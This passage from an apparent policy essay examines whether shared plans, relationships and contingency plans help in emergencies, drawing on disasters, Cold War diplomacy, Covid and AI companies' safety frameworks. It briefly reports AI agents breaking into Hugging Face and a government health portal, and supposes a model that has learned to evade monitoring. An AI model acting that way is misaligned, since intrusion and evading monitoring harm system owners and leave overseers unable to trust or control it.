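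Organisations that plan together also need to share what only one of them knows. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.42 between team performance and information sharing, counting both what everyone knows and what only some members know. Konradt and colleagues warn that teams tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In a meeting between AI companies and a regulator, the missing information might be how well an unreleased model performs, which a company has good reasons to keep from its competitors. The company can tell only the regulator, but then the other companies' understanding of the situation stays incomplete.

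The link between how teams deal with outsiders and how well they perform also varies widely. *A Contingency Framework for the Performance Consequences of Team Boundary Management* reports an average correlation of 0.32 across 295 results, with a standard deviation of 0.34. If the results are normally distributed, about one in six is negative, though some of the spread is due to chance.

AI agents would add a difficulty that these experiments on people don't address. A company can easily make the agents' understanding similar by giving every copy of a model the same briefing, but every copy would also repeat any error in it. Keeping people's understanding of the agents accurate would be harder, because a developer might replace its best model several times during the crunch period. Staff who had learned when to expect a warning from the old model could be wrong about the new one.

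### What people could agree on beforehand

Nobody can build an accurate shared picture of a particular AI emergency in advance, but people can agree on how they will work together. Fisher (2014), in *Distinguishing Between Taskwork and Teamwork Planning in Teams*, separates this kind of planning from planning the task itself. Teams may lose little by concentrating on teamwork planning. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that members' similar or accurate understanding of the task and of the team were about equally related to performance overall (0.31 and 0.27), although understanding of the task was much more strongly related to performance where someone judged the results.

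Participants could start by establishing who can legally and practically order a model's shutdown, who would carry out the order and who could overrule it. They could also agree on what the words that trigger action mean, to avoid a dispute like the one over Anthropic's threshold. They could then learn who knows what. The original pooled results suggest that knowing this helps performance more than having similar knowledge does (0.44 against 0.32). But in a 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, similar or accurate knowledge had the stronger relationship with performance, so planners should probably work on both. Participants could also settle which observations would make them drop the plan, and who may say so.

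An organiser could easily check whether an exercise had achieved this by asking each participant separately, before and after it, who has the authority to do what and whom they would call about a given problem. Comparing the answers with one another would show how similar the participants' understanding is, and comparing them with the law, the contracts and the current staff list would show how accurate it is. If ten people name six different officials who could order a shutdown, they don't yet have a shared model. The organiser should repeat the questions six months later and include people who have since taken over a participant's job.

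Good answers on a questionnaire still don't show that a group can cope with a surprise. To test that, the organisers would need an unannounced simulation, as they would in a trial with hospitals or city governments. Observers could time how long planners and non-planners took to notice that the situation was unfamiliar, and count how often people passed on information without being asked. If the planners agreed more closely on the questionnaire but did no better in the simulation, that would be evidence against the theory for groups of this kind.

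## Do relationships formed before a crisis change how it ends?

People who plan together get to know each other, and those contacts may still help after they abandon the plan. Social scientists call the trust, contacts and habits of mutual help among people or organisations social capital. Findings about social capital in one setting may not hold in another, because neighbours in a disaster mostly want the same thing, public agencies share a goal but may compete over who is in charge, and rival governments may have opposed interests.

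### Neighbours in Kobe and on the tsunami coast

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich has done much of the research on communities. In *The power of people* (2011), he studied why the population of some wards in Kobe, Japan, recovered faster than that of others after the January 1995 earthquake, which killed more than 6,000 people. He measured social capital by the number of nonprofit organisations that residents created, relative to population. This measure predicted recovery better than damage, population density, wealth or education did.

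His evidence covers only nine wards, though over many years, and residents may start more organisations because their ward is recovering. His comparison of two neighbourhoods avoids the second problem. People in Mano had campaigned together against factory pollution since the 1960s, and when fires broke out after the earthquake they formed bucket brigades. In Mikura, which had no such history, residents watched their houses burn. But the two neighbourhoods may also have differed in many other ways, such as how close the first fires were.

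Aldrich and Sawada (2015), in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, compared a larger sample, 133 municipalities in north-eastern Japan, after the tsunami of March 2011, which killed nobody in some places and about 10 per cent of residents in others. Wave height mattered a great deal, but places with more social capital lost a smaller share of their people, even after allowing for wave height and for differences in population, infrastructure and politics. This is plausible because most of the dead were over 60, and on much of the coast neighbours had half an hour or more after the earthquake to help people who couldn't reach high ground alone.

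Aldrich and Sawada used low crime rates as a sign of trust, and this measure is the weak point. Crime also tends to be low in small, settled places, where people may know the evacuation routes better or remember stories of earlier tsunamis. Part of the apparent effect of trust could come from local knowledge.

Close ties can also get people killed. Under *tendenko*, a traditional rule on that coast, people should run for high ground at once without looking for their families, because people in earlier generations had died searching for each other. More than 200 volunteer firefighters died in 2011, many of them while closing floodgates or helping others to leave.

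Strong groups may protect themselves at other people's expense. After Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans officials needed sites for trailers to house people who had lost their homes. Aldrich and Crook (2008) found in *Strong Civil Society as a Double-Edged Sword* that areas with higher voter turnout, their measure of civic engagement, were due to receive fewer trailers. In southern India after the 2004 tsunami, Aldrich found that villages with strong councils were better at getting aid, but the councils often left out Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, and other outsiders. In an AI emergency, a close circle of companies and officials might likewise protect its own members while countries with no contacts in it learn of the danger last.

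### Agencies at the Pentagon and the World Trade Center

The official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 judged the emergency response at the Pentagon mainly a success. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) attributes this to the professional trust responders already had in each other, their common command system, and the region's joint approach to emergencies. Many responders had worked together at earlier events and exercises, and some were preparing for meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank later that month.

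After the September 11 attack on the Pentagon, a county fire department took command at the site, although the FBI led the investigation. At 9:55 a.m. the commander ordered people away from the damaged section. It collapsed two minutes later, and no responders were injured. An order like that works only if people from other agencies obey it.

In New York, the police and fire departments each considered itself operationally autonomous, and neither was ready to coordinate fully with the other in a major incident. The city had set up an emergency management office in 1996, partly to solve this problem, but its command centre was next to the towers and staff had to abandon it on the morning of September 11. When the North Tower fell, many firefighters inside either had not heard the order to leave or did not know that the South Tower had already collapsed. The fire department lost 343 people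 that day.

Relationships don't explain the whole difference. The commission called New York's task far more difficult. The Pentagon responders had one site, close to the ground and easy to secure, with no other buildings nearby. They still had serious trouble with radios and with people who turned up without orders. The commission said there were too many variables to estimate how many people died because of poor coordination in New York, and it found that poor coordination had not harmed the evacuation of civilians.

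New York's police and firefighters met constantly, but they had a long rivalry and no settled agreement about who would command whom. In *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, Moynihan (2009) studied several American emergencies, including the Pentagon attack and Katrina, in which responders used or tried to use the same kind of command system, which places many organisations under one temporary hierarchy. He found that organisations still shared and contested authority within it, and that trust had to supplement formal control. The same command system can therefore work in one emergency and fail in another. Katrina was much larger than the Pentagon attack and involved many more organisations, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

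In *Interagency Communication Networks During Emergencies*, Kapucu (2006) examined communication between agencies after the World Trade Center attack and stressed the role of "boundary spanners", people who connect their own organisation with others. This fits DeChurch and Marks' laboratory finding that training the leaders who link several teams can improve the performance of the whole system. It also suggests that an AI company could prepare at little expense, because it may need only a few people who know whom to call at its rivals and regulators.

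A slow emergency leaves time to form relationships during the response. In *Learning under Uncertainty*, Moynihan (2008) also studied a 2002–2003 outbreak of poultry disease in California. The responders learned much of what they needed during the campaign, which took most of a year. Relationships formed beforehand should matter most when the first few hours or days decide the outcome, and least in a crunch period that unfolds over many months.

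### Washington and Moscow

Rivals can also use their contacts to deceive each other. From May 1961 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met often with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington. In October 1962 Bolshakov passed on an assurance from Moscow that the weapons it was sending to Cuba were defensive. American spy planes then photographed nuclear missile sites there. The relationship had given the Kennedys a reason to believe the false assurance, and Bolshakov may not have known it was false.

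During the Cuban missile crisis, ordinary communication was dangerously slow. On 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a long letter proposing a way out, and it took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy sent its cables through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger.

On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, who had been Soviet ambassador for only about seven months. Kennedy offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, but Fursenko and Naftali (1997), who worked in Soviet archives, argue in *One Hell of a Gamble* that he had decided to give way before he heard about the meeting. The contact probably made the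 settlement easier to accept and to keep, but it is harder to show that it prevented a war.

Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. It carried text rather than speech to give each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake during the war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. By then Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power, but the hotline was still running because it belonged to the two governments and had its own staff and routine.

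Hotlines and other contacts between governments are least dependable when tension is highest, because either side may show displeasure by refusing to talk. In August 2022, China suspended some military talks with the United States in protest at an American politician's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China refused the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

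### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Little followed, and a new American administration took office the next January. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place during trade negotiations in the United States in September. Both countries sent different officials this time. Diplomats and security staff had met in Geneva, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the new talks.

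At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI". Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

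*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group, reported in November that the two governments had confirmed a second session for the 27th. It is unclear whether that session went ahead or whether the channel is working yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and Trump promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that details of the channel were still to come.

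In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This is realistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped in that case.

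Reporting rules may cause the most delay. California's SB 53 generally gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or twenty-four hours if people are in imminent danger. By the time an American official learned of an incident that way and warned Beijing, Chinese security staff might already have found it themselves.

Both sides also have reasons to keep quiet. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see this too, and may share less as a result. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited agreement might be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought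 that talks could help both governments understand the risks.

The armed forces of the two countries have more practice. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their work on an accident-prevention memorandum has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

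An understanding between leaders is even more fragile. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. If the two countries later disagree about whether a weapon system breaks that understanding, they will have no agreed text to consult.

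### Ties between AI developers

The leading AI companies have worked together on safety several times, although they compete for the same customers and staff. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. At about the same time, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to its models for breaking its terms of use. The joint testing shows that rivals can cooperate on safety during a commercial dispute.

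Individual researchers also work across company lines, as OpenAI and Anthropic staff did on Chan and colleagues' paper. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several rival developers warned that companies could lose the ability to check a model's intentions by reading its written reasoning. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking developers not to punish staff who raise concerns in public.

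These cases show only that the ties exist. Publishing test results a few weeks after a friendly exercise poses little risk to a company. A company would find it much harder to tell a competitor within hours that its own newest model had learned to evade monitoring, because the competitor would also learn that the model existed and something about what it could do. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on, especially if they want to slow down together. In a crunch period, a safety researcher who trusts a counterpart at another company may still need a lawyer's permission to talk, so companies would save time by deciding beforehand what staff may disclose in an emergency.

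### Turnover and closeness

Relationships between individuals disappear quickly as people change jobs. Suppose two officials in different organisations know each other, and each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both are still in post after two years is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With five such pairs and independent departures, the chance that at least one pair is still in place is about 93 per cent. Several modest connections are therefore a safer basis for lasting contact than one close one, although an election can remove all five officials on one side at once.

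The American-Chinese arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and some forecasts place the crunch period after that.

Staff turnover also creates contacts between AI companies. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can still call former colleagues. But the new employer may not know which of its staff have such contacts, and can't count on these contacts being available.

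Close ties can also make people worse judges of each other. Uzzi (1996), in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness*, studied clothing firms in New York. Firms with close, trusting business partners were less likely to fail, up to a point. Firms that dealt almost entirely with close partners did worse, and Uzzi suggested that they became cut off from new information. Firms that combined close ties with more distant ones did best.

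Something similar could happen to the outside investigators whom developers called in during 2026. METR needed Anthropic's trust to see its internal data and will need it again for another visit, so its staff have a reason to be tactful. A regulator who hopes to work for a developer later has a similar motive. An organisation can reduce the danger by giving the final judgement to people who did not help build the relationship, though they will know less about the company.

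### What would settle how much ties matter

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who measured ties indirectly or started with a success and looked back for its causes. Researchers could get better evidence by asking people in many towns or agencies now whom they know and trust, then waiting for emergencies. Hundreds of floods and fires occur every year, so the wait would not be long. Because people would answer before the disaster, a good outcome couldn't influence their answers.

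An experiment could test whether relationships help beyond a shared plan. Researchers could give pairs of organisations, such as a hospital and a power company, the same written plan, then randomly assign half of the pairs to two joint exercises and the other half to the same hours of separate training. Before an unannounced simulation six months later, they would replace the main contacts in some pairs from each half. If the jointly trained pairs did better only with their original contacts, the benefit came from personal ties and would fade with turnover. If they also did better with new contacts, joint training had changed how the organisations worked.

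Real incidents at AI developers could supply some of the evidence. An industry body could record how long each company took to warn others it had put at risk, and whether the people who made and received the call already knew each other. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies on good terms may also have less to hide. The body could reduce that problem by sending each company a mock warning at an unannounced hour and telling only a few senior people beforehand. The United States and China could test their channel the same way, and measure how long someone with the authority to act takes to reply.

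## Why existing contingency plans go unused

Officials who know and trust each other may still fail to use a plan. In early 2020 the White House ignored an outbreak guide left by the previous administration, though it did use another plan. In August 2005 the U.S. government had a new national disaster plan, but the officials in charge activated it only after Hurricane Katrina had struck.

### The pandemic playbook

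In 2016, after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, finished a *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*. For each stage of an outbreak, the 69-page playbook lists questions to ask, the agencies that could answer them, and decisions that might have to go to senior officials. Its top tier of dangerous pathogens includes coronaviruses and new kinds of influenza.

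Many of its prompts fit early 2020 closely. Officials were to check whether testing was keeping up with cases, whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and what would signal that supplies were running out. They were also to decide early whether to ask Congress for money, and to choose a single federal spokesperson. One infected traveller arriving in the United States is enough to start the stage called "credible threat", so that stage had begun by 21 January 2020, when the government announced the first American case.

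People disagree about how useful the playbook was. Ron Klain, who had coordinated the Ebola response, described it in Good Morning America's *'They didn't run the plays'* as a step-by-step process for ramping up testing and tracing. But the Covid Crisis Group, scholars led by the former director of the 9/11 Commission, Philip Zelikow, judged that it "did not actually diagram any plays" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the COVID War*, 2023).

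The text is closer to the scholars' description. It lists measures such as closing schools and cancelling large gatherings, but doesn't explain how to produce millions of tests. It also says that one of its main sections is no substitute for a full operational plan. Officials who followed it would have asked good questions sooner, but someone would still have had to work out the answers.

### Who knew about it

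A week before Donald Trump's first inauguration, the outgoing administration led his team through a pandemic exercise. Chris Lu, a former Obama official, said that thirty Trump officials attended and that the vast majority had left the government by March 2020, according to The Hill's *Obama officials walked Trump aides through global pandemic exercise in 2017* (2020). The new administration was also briefed on the pandemic playbook in its first year. The playbook was then shelved, according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), which cites Politico.

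In May 2020, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell said the Obama administration had left no game plan for a pandemic. Three days later he admitted his mistake, Axios (2020) reported, and said he didn't know enough to comment on whether anyone had followed the plan.

### The plan the government used instead

On 15 May the press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, replied that the administration had something better. She called the playbook a "thin packet of paper" and held up two documents that she said had replaced it. According to the White House transcript, these were the 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan (PanCAP) and the report on Crimson Contagion, a large pandemic exercise of August 2019.

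This reply is partly correct. The federal government did work from the PanCAP, which was written for influenza. Slides in *COVID-19 (2019-nCoV)* (2020), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prepared on 12 February, take their assumptions and list of decisions from it. They also place the country in the "credible threat" phase, as the playbook would have done. The government then adapted the PanCAP into a Covid plan of about 100 pages, dated 13 March. KFF's *U.S. Government Urges Americans To Enact Social Distancing Guidance* (2020) reports that Trump declared a national emergency that day.

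The rest of the reply is weaker. The playbook was meant to complement the PanCAP, so having the PanCAP was no reason to drop the playbook. The exercise report could not replace the playbook either, because it is not a plan. McEnany quoted a criticism from that report as though it concerned the papers Obama had left, but HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) directs it at a general presidential directive on managing emergencies. The report also criticises the PanCAP for not setting out how the government should be organised when HHS was in charge. When a reporter asked whether the exercise had shown the need for early and extensive testing, McEnany said she wasn't aware of exactly what it had revealed about that.

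The gap in the PanCAP soon mattered. According to its summary, the U.S. government's March plan made HHS the lead agency, with the vice-president directing the whole effort. Within a week, the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of operations.

So in 2020 officials ignored one plan, used another, and had to decide during the emergency who was in command, a question an exercise had raised months before. Using the playbook might have led them to make some decisions earlier, but it would not have settled that question or supplied the missing tests.

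### Hurricane Katrina

After the September 2001 attacks, the president ordered a single plan for all large emergencies, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the National Response Plan in December 2004. The plan let the secretary of homeland security designate an "Incident of National Significance" and appoint one official to coordinate the federal effort. An annex on catastrophes allowed agencies to send help without waiting for states to request it.

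Hurricane Katrina came ashore on Monday 29 August 2005. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, designated it an Incident of National Significance on the evening of the 30th, and nobody ever invoked the National Response Plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex. A select committee of the House of Representatives argued in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that he should have acted by the Saturday, when forecasters expected a very strong hurricane to hit New Orleans and the president had already declared an emergency in Louisiana. The committee concluded that he had carried out his duties under the plan "late, ineffectively, or not at all". Partisan exaggeration is unlikely, because most Democrats boycotted the inquiry and it was largely Republicans judging a Republican administration.

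The effect of the delay is harder to judge. FEMA had moved large supplies towards the coast before the storm without any designation. The storm also destroyed the telephone and radio systems needed to coordinate a faster response. The annex would probably have mattered more than the designation, since local governments that had lost their communications couldn't ask for what they needed.

### Forgotten or disowned

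The crisis researchers Allan McConnell and Lynn Drennan argue in *Mission Impossible? Planning and Preparing for Crisis* (2006) that because crises are rare, daily business takes priority over preparing for them. They add that plans assume an order that crises disrupt, that planning must cross organisations that each protect their own territory, and that realistic exercises cost money. They conclude that good preparation is difficult but possible. These obstacles explain why preparation is often poor, but even a fairly good plan may go unused.

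One reason a plan goes unused is that nobody still in office feels responsible for it. In 2018 the White House merged the directorate that had worked on global health security into a larger one. McEnany said the number of experts on biological threats stayed the same, but the head of the old directorate left and no remaining unit worked mainly on pandemics. The playbook was also marked "Not for Public Distribution", so governors and hospital managers could hardly have pressed the White House to follow it.

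Congress later required the White House to have an office for pandemic preparedness. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the office had 15 employees in 2024 and has two in 2026. A law can therefore make an office responsible for a plan but leave it with almost no staff to maintain it.

Officials may also dislike a plan because of who wrote it. McEnany's contrast between a thin packet and "robust" Trump reports suggests this, although she was defending the administration after the fact, when it had reason to belittle what it had not used. Wilkinson argued in the Victorian era that no general would stake his reputation on a plan he had no part in, which could be true even without political hostility.

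### Triggers that nobody could read

Both cases offer clearer evidence that officials hesitated because they couldn't tell whether it was time to act. In the HHS slides of February 2020, the signs for moving from containment (tracing and isolating each case) to mitigation (slowing the spread with measures such as closing schools) were still marked "Proposed", and one was marked "For Discussion". One of the signs, the discovery in more than three places of infections with no known link to travel or to another case, was listed both as a sign for stepping up containment and as a sign for giving it up.

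Officials could find such infections only by testing people who had no obvious reason to be infected. Yet the slides also list as a gap that only public health laboratories could run the tests. Another proposed trigger required more than three generations of transmission in several separate places. If a generation takes about five days, the virus would have been spreading there for at least two weeks before anyone could say the trigger had been met.

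The National Response Plan was also unclear about when it applied. Its text treated every emergency declared by the president as an Incident of National Significance, so on one reading Katrina had become one on the Saturday. Chertoff made a separate designation three days later, as if it were needed. Officials also disagreed about whether the annex on catastrophes covered hurricanes, which give days of warning, or only disasters that arrive without warning.

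Many proposed AI triggers share the weakness of the February 2020 list. A government plan that starts when AI doubles a company's research speed depends on measurements that only that company can make. Cotra's dispute with Anthropic over its research threshold shows how easily people can disagree in such cases.

### Resources that were not there

The Crimson Contagion exercise brought together 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. It found that HHS could not instruct other departments and had too little money for a severe pandemic, and that the country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccine. HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic virus appeared. The report's opening message is dated 9 December 2019.

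The exercise identified the problem, but nobody had time to fix it. The White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion on 24 February, and Trump signed a law providing $8.3 billion on 6 March. By then other countries were competing for the same masks, as the report had predicted.

New Orleans had planned to use school and city buses to evacuate residents without cars, but it had not arranged for enough drivers, and the flood ruined many of the buses. Officials had worked through a very similar storm in the July 2004 Hurricane Pam exercise, but the House committee found that they had only partly applied its lessons.

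### The cost of acting

Even when a trigger is clear and resources are available, a leader may wait, because acting on a false alarm does visible damage and the leader takes the blame. On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), warned Americans that disruption to daily life might be severe. Share prices fell and President Trump was furious. In April, The New York Times reported that health officials had been about to recommend mitigation to him, but the meeting never took place. He announced distancing guidelines on 16 March, about three weeks after Messonnier's warning.

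In New Orleans, the mayor ordered a mandatory evacuation on Sunday morning, less than a day before Katrina made landfall. The local newspaper had reported the day before that city lawyers were studying whether hotels and other businesses could hold the city liable for their losses.

An AI emergency could raise this cost a great deal. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, the machine-learning researcher Tegan Maharaj (2025) puts human backups before off switches. She expects that people won't switch off an AI system if they have no working human substitute, because the economic loss would be too large. Her talk includes no data, but both American cases fit the argument. A hospital that can still schedule operations by hand will find it much easier to disconnect its AI system than one that has dismissed the staff who knew how to do it.

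### Plans written because someone required them

Some organisations write plans mainly to comply with a rule, as the oil companies did in the Gulf of Mexico. Neither American case is a good example of this, because nobody required the playbook, and although a presidential order required the National Response Plan, it was clearly meant to be used.

Several American agencies formally require the health bodies they fund or oversee to review their response after an emergency, according to the National Academies. There is no standard way of conducting these reviews, and fear of legal liability discourages candour. Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy's *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006) found that reports on different disasters repeatedly identify the same problems, including unclear command and poor communication. A health body can meet the requirement by writing a report, and few rules oblige it to fix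 the problems the report describes.

### Two plans that people used

A new administration can use a plan that the other party wrote. In 2005 George W. Bush's government produced a pandemic influenza plan, which was 396 pages long according to The Dispatch's *Did the Obama Administration Leave Behind Any Kind of Pandemic Plan?* In April 2009, three months after Obama took office, a new influenza virus reached the United States. The Senate had not yet confirmed his health secretary, and the CDC had only an acting director.

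Career staff followed the plan anyway. They declared a public health emergency within days and sent states a quarter of the national stockpile of antiviral drugs. They advised schools with cases to close, then withdrew the advice in early May when the illness looked milder than they had feared. A former official who had pressed for the planning told Good Morning America that the response proved the planning was worthwhile. But she was praising her own work, and the fairly mild virus was an easy test of the plan. Much of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

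Several things differed from 2020. The disease was the one the plan described, Congress had spent billions of dollars preparing for it, and the staff who had practised the plan were still at the CDC. The plan was also politically easier to carry out, since few of the measures disrupted the economy. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, but a plan can clearly still be used after a change of party.

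The other example comes from Katrina itself. In September 2004, people fleeing Hurricane Ivan sat for hours in traffic around New Orleans. Louisiana then rewrote its plan for contraflow, in which police open all lanes of a motorway to outbound traffic. On the Saturday afternoon before Katrina, the state police began contraflow and kept it going for about 25 hours. More than a million people left the area, and the House committee judged that the evacuation of the general population had gone relatively well.

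The people who carried out this plan had seen an earlier version fail the year before and had corrected it. They also controlled everything it needed (roads, barriers and police officers), much as Moltke's staff controlled the Prussian trains. The plan did nothing for people without cars, who depended on the buses to escape.

### Designing a plan for use

The best test of whether a written plan helps in an emergency comes from surgery. For *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest, some with checklists and some from memory. Teams missed 6 per cent of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23 per cent without them. The checklists were short and within reach, and each began from a condition the team could see. But the researchers had handed them out and introduced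 them, so the trial doesn't show whether a team would look for one. Unlike surgeons, people planning for an AI crunch period also don't know which crises to expect.

Experiments on individuals also give some support for observable triggers. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests of plans that tie an action to a specific cue ("if this happens, I will do that"). People with such plans did about two-thirds of a standard deviation better at reaching their goals. Most of the goals were personal, such as exercising, where nobody else could veto the action, and no comparable experiment covers ministries.

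In 2020 the United Nations settled money and authority before a disaster by agreeing to pay for help in Bangladesh as soon as forecasts showed a high probability of severe flooding. It paid thousands of households in July, before the water peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that families who received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating than similar families who received nothing. That comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early, but the payments do show that officials will act on a forecast when the decision has already been made.

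American experience supports this. Amy Pope, who worked on the White House's Ebola response, said at an event recorded by the One Health Commission that officials had needed contingency funding during the outbreak. Congress later created a reserve for infectious diseases, and in January 2020 HHS drew on its $105 million within days of the first American case. That was about 1 per cent of what the Crimson Contagion report had called for, and the rest had to wait for legislation. For an AI emergency, the equivalent would be a law that already states who may order a model's shutdown and who pays for the losses.

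Giving the plan a named owner is sensible, but so far it is only advice. The 2009 response suggests that the owner should be a career official or a permanent office rather than a political appointee, since some appointee posts were vacant when the virus arrived. The owner also needs enough rank to reach the decision-maker directly, because a planner who has to go through a chain of approvals like Open Philanthropy's will probably be too late.

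Regular renewal is also mostly untested. Louisiana's traffic plan improved because its owners had used it and then changed it, while the federal government had no time to act on the findings of the Crimson Contagion exercise. An exercise is therefore more useful if someone sets a date for fixing the problems it reveals and checks in a later exercise whether they were fixed. New leaders could be asked to run an exercise in their first month and then sign or rewrite the plan, which would make it their own. Researchers could test this cheaply by having some cities require it of newly elected mayors, then comparing how soon mayors in those cities and others opened the plan in the next real emergency.

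## Did AI developers follow their own safety plans under pressure?

AI developers should find it easier than governments to use their own plans. The company that writes a safety framework also trains the models, owns the computers and employs the people who would have to stop the work. It doesn't have to persuade another department, and it has no reason to reject the plan as a predecessor's. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks in 2023, and in 2026 both had to decide what to do about commitments that had become expensive or urgent.

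### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required the company to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which no longer contains this pledge.

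The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its safety targets are now nonbinding public goals, and the company will grade itself on them. Anthropic also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had been much harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. American health officials had a similar problem with their triggers in February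 2020. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

In 2023 Anthropic described the safeguards for the next levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. It carried out the detailed part, activating the third level in May 2025. That level included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build them. The pledge to pause mattered most for the undefined safeguards. Anthropic says it could have defined these to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

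People who had relied on the pledge were angry. An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz regretted the loss of firm commitments but thought it better to drop them openly than to break them quietly just before a release.

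Later in the year, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks anyway, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. So a company can pause without having pledged to. But outsiders had no reason to expect the delay, and they could not have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had decided against it.

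### OpenAI's threshold for Astra

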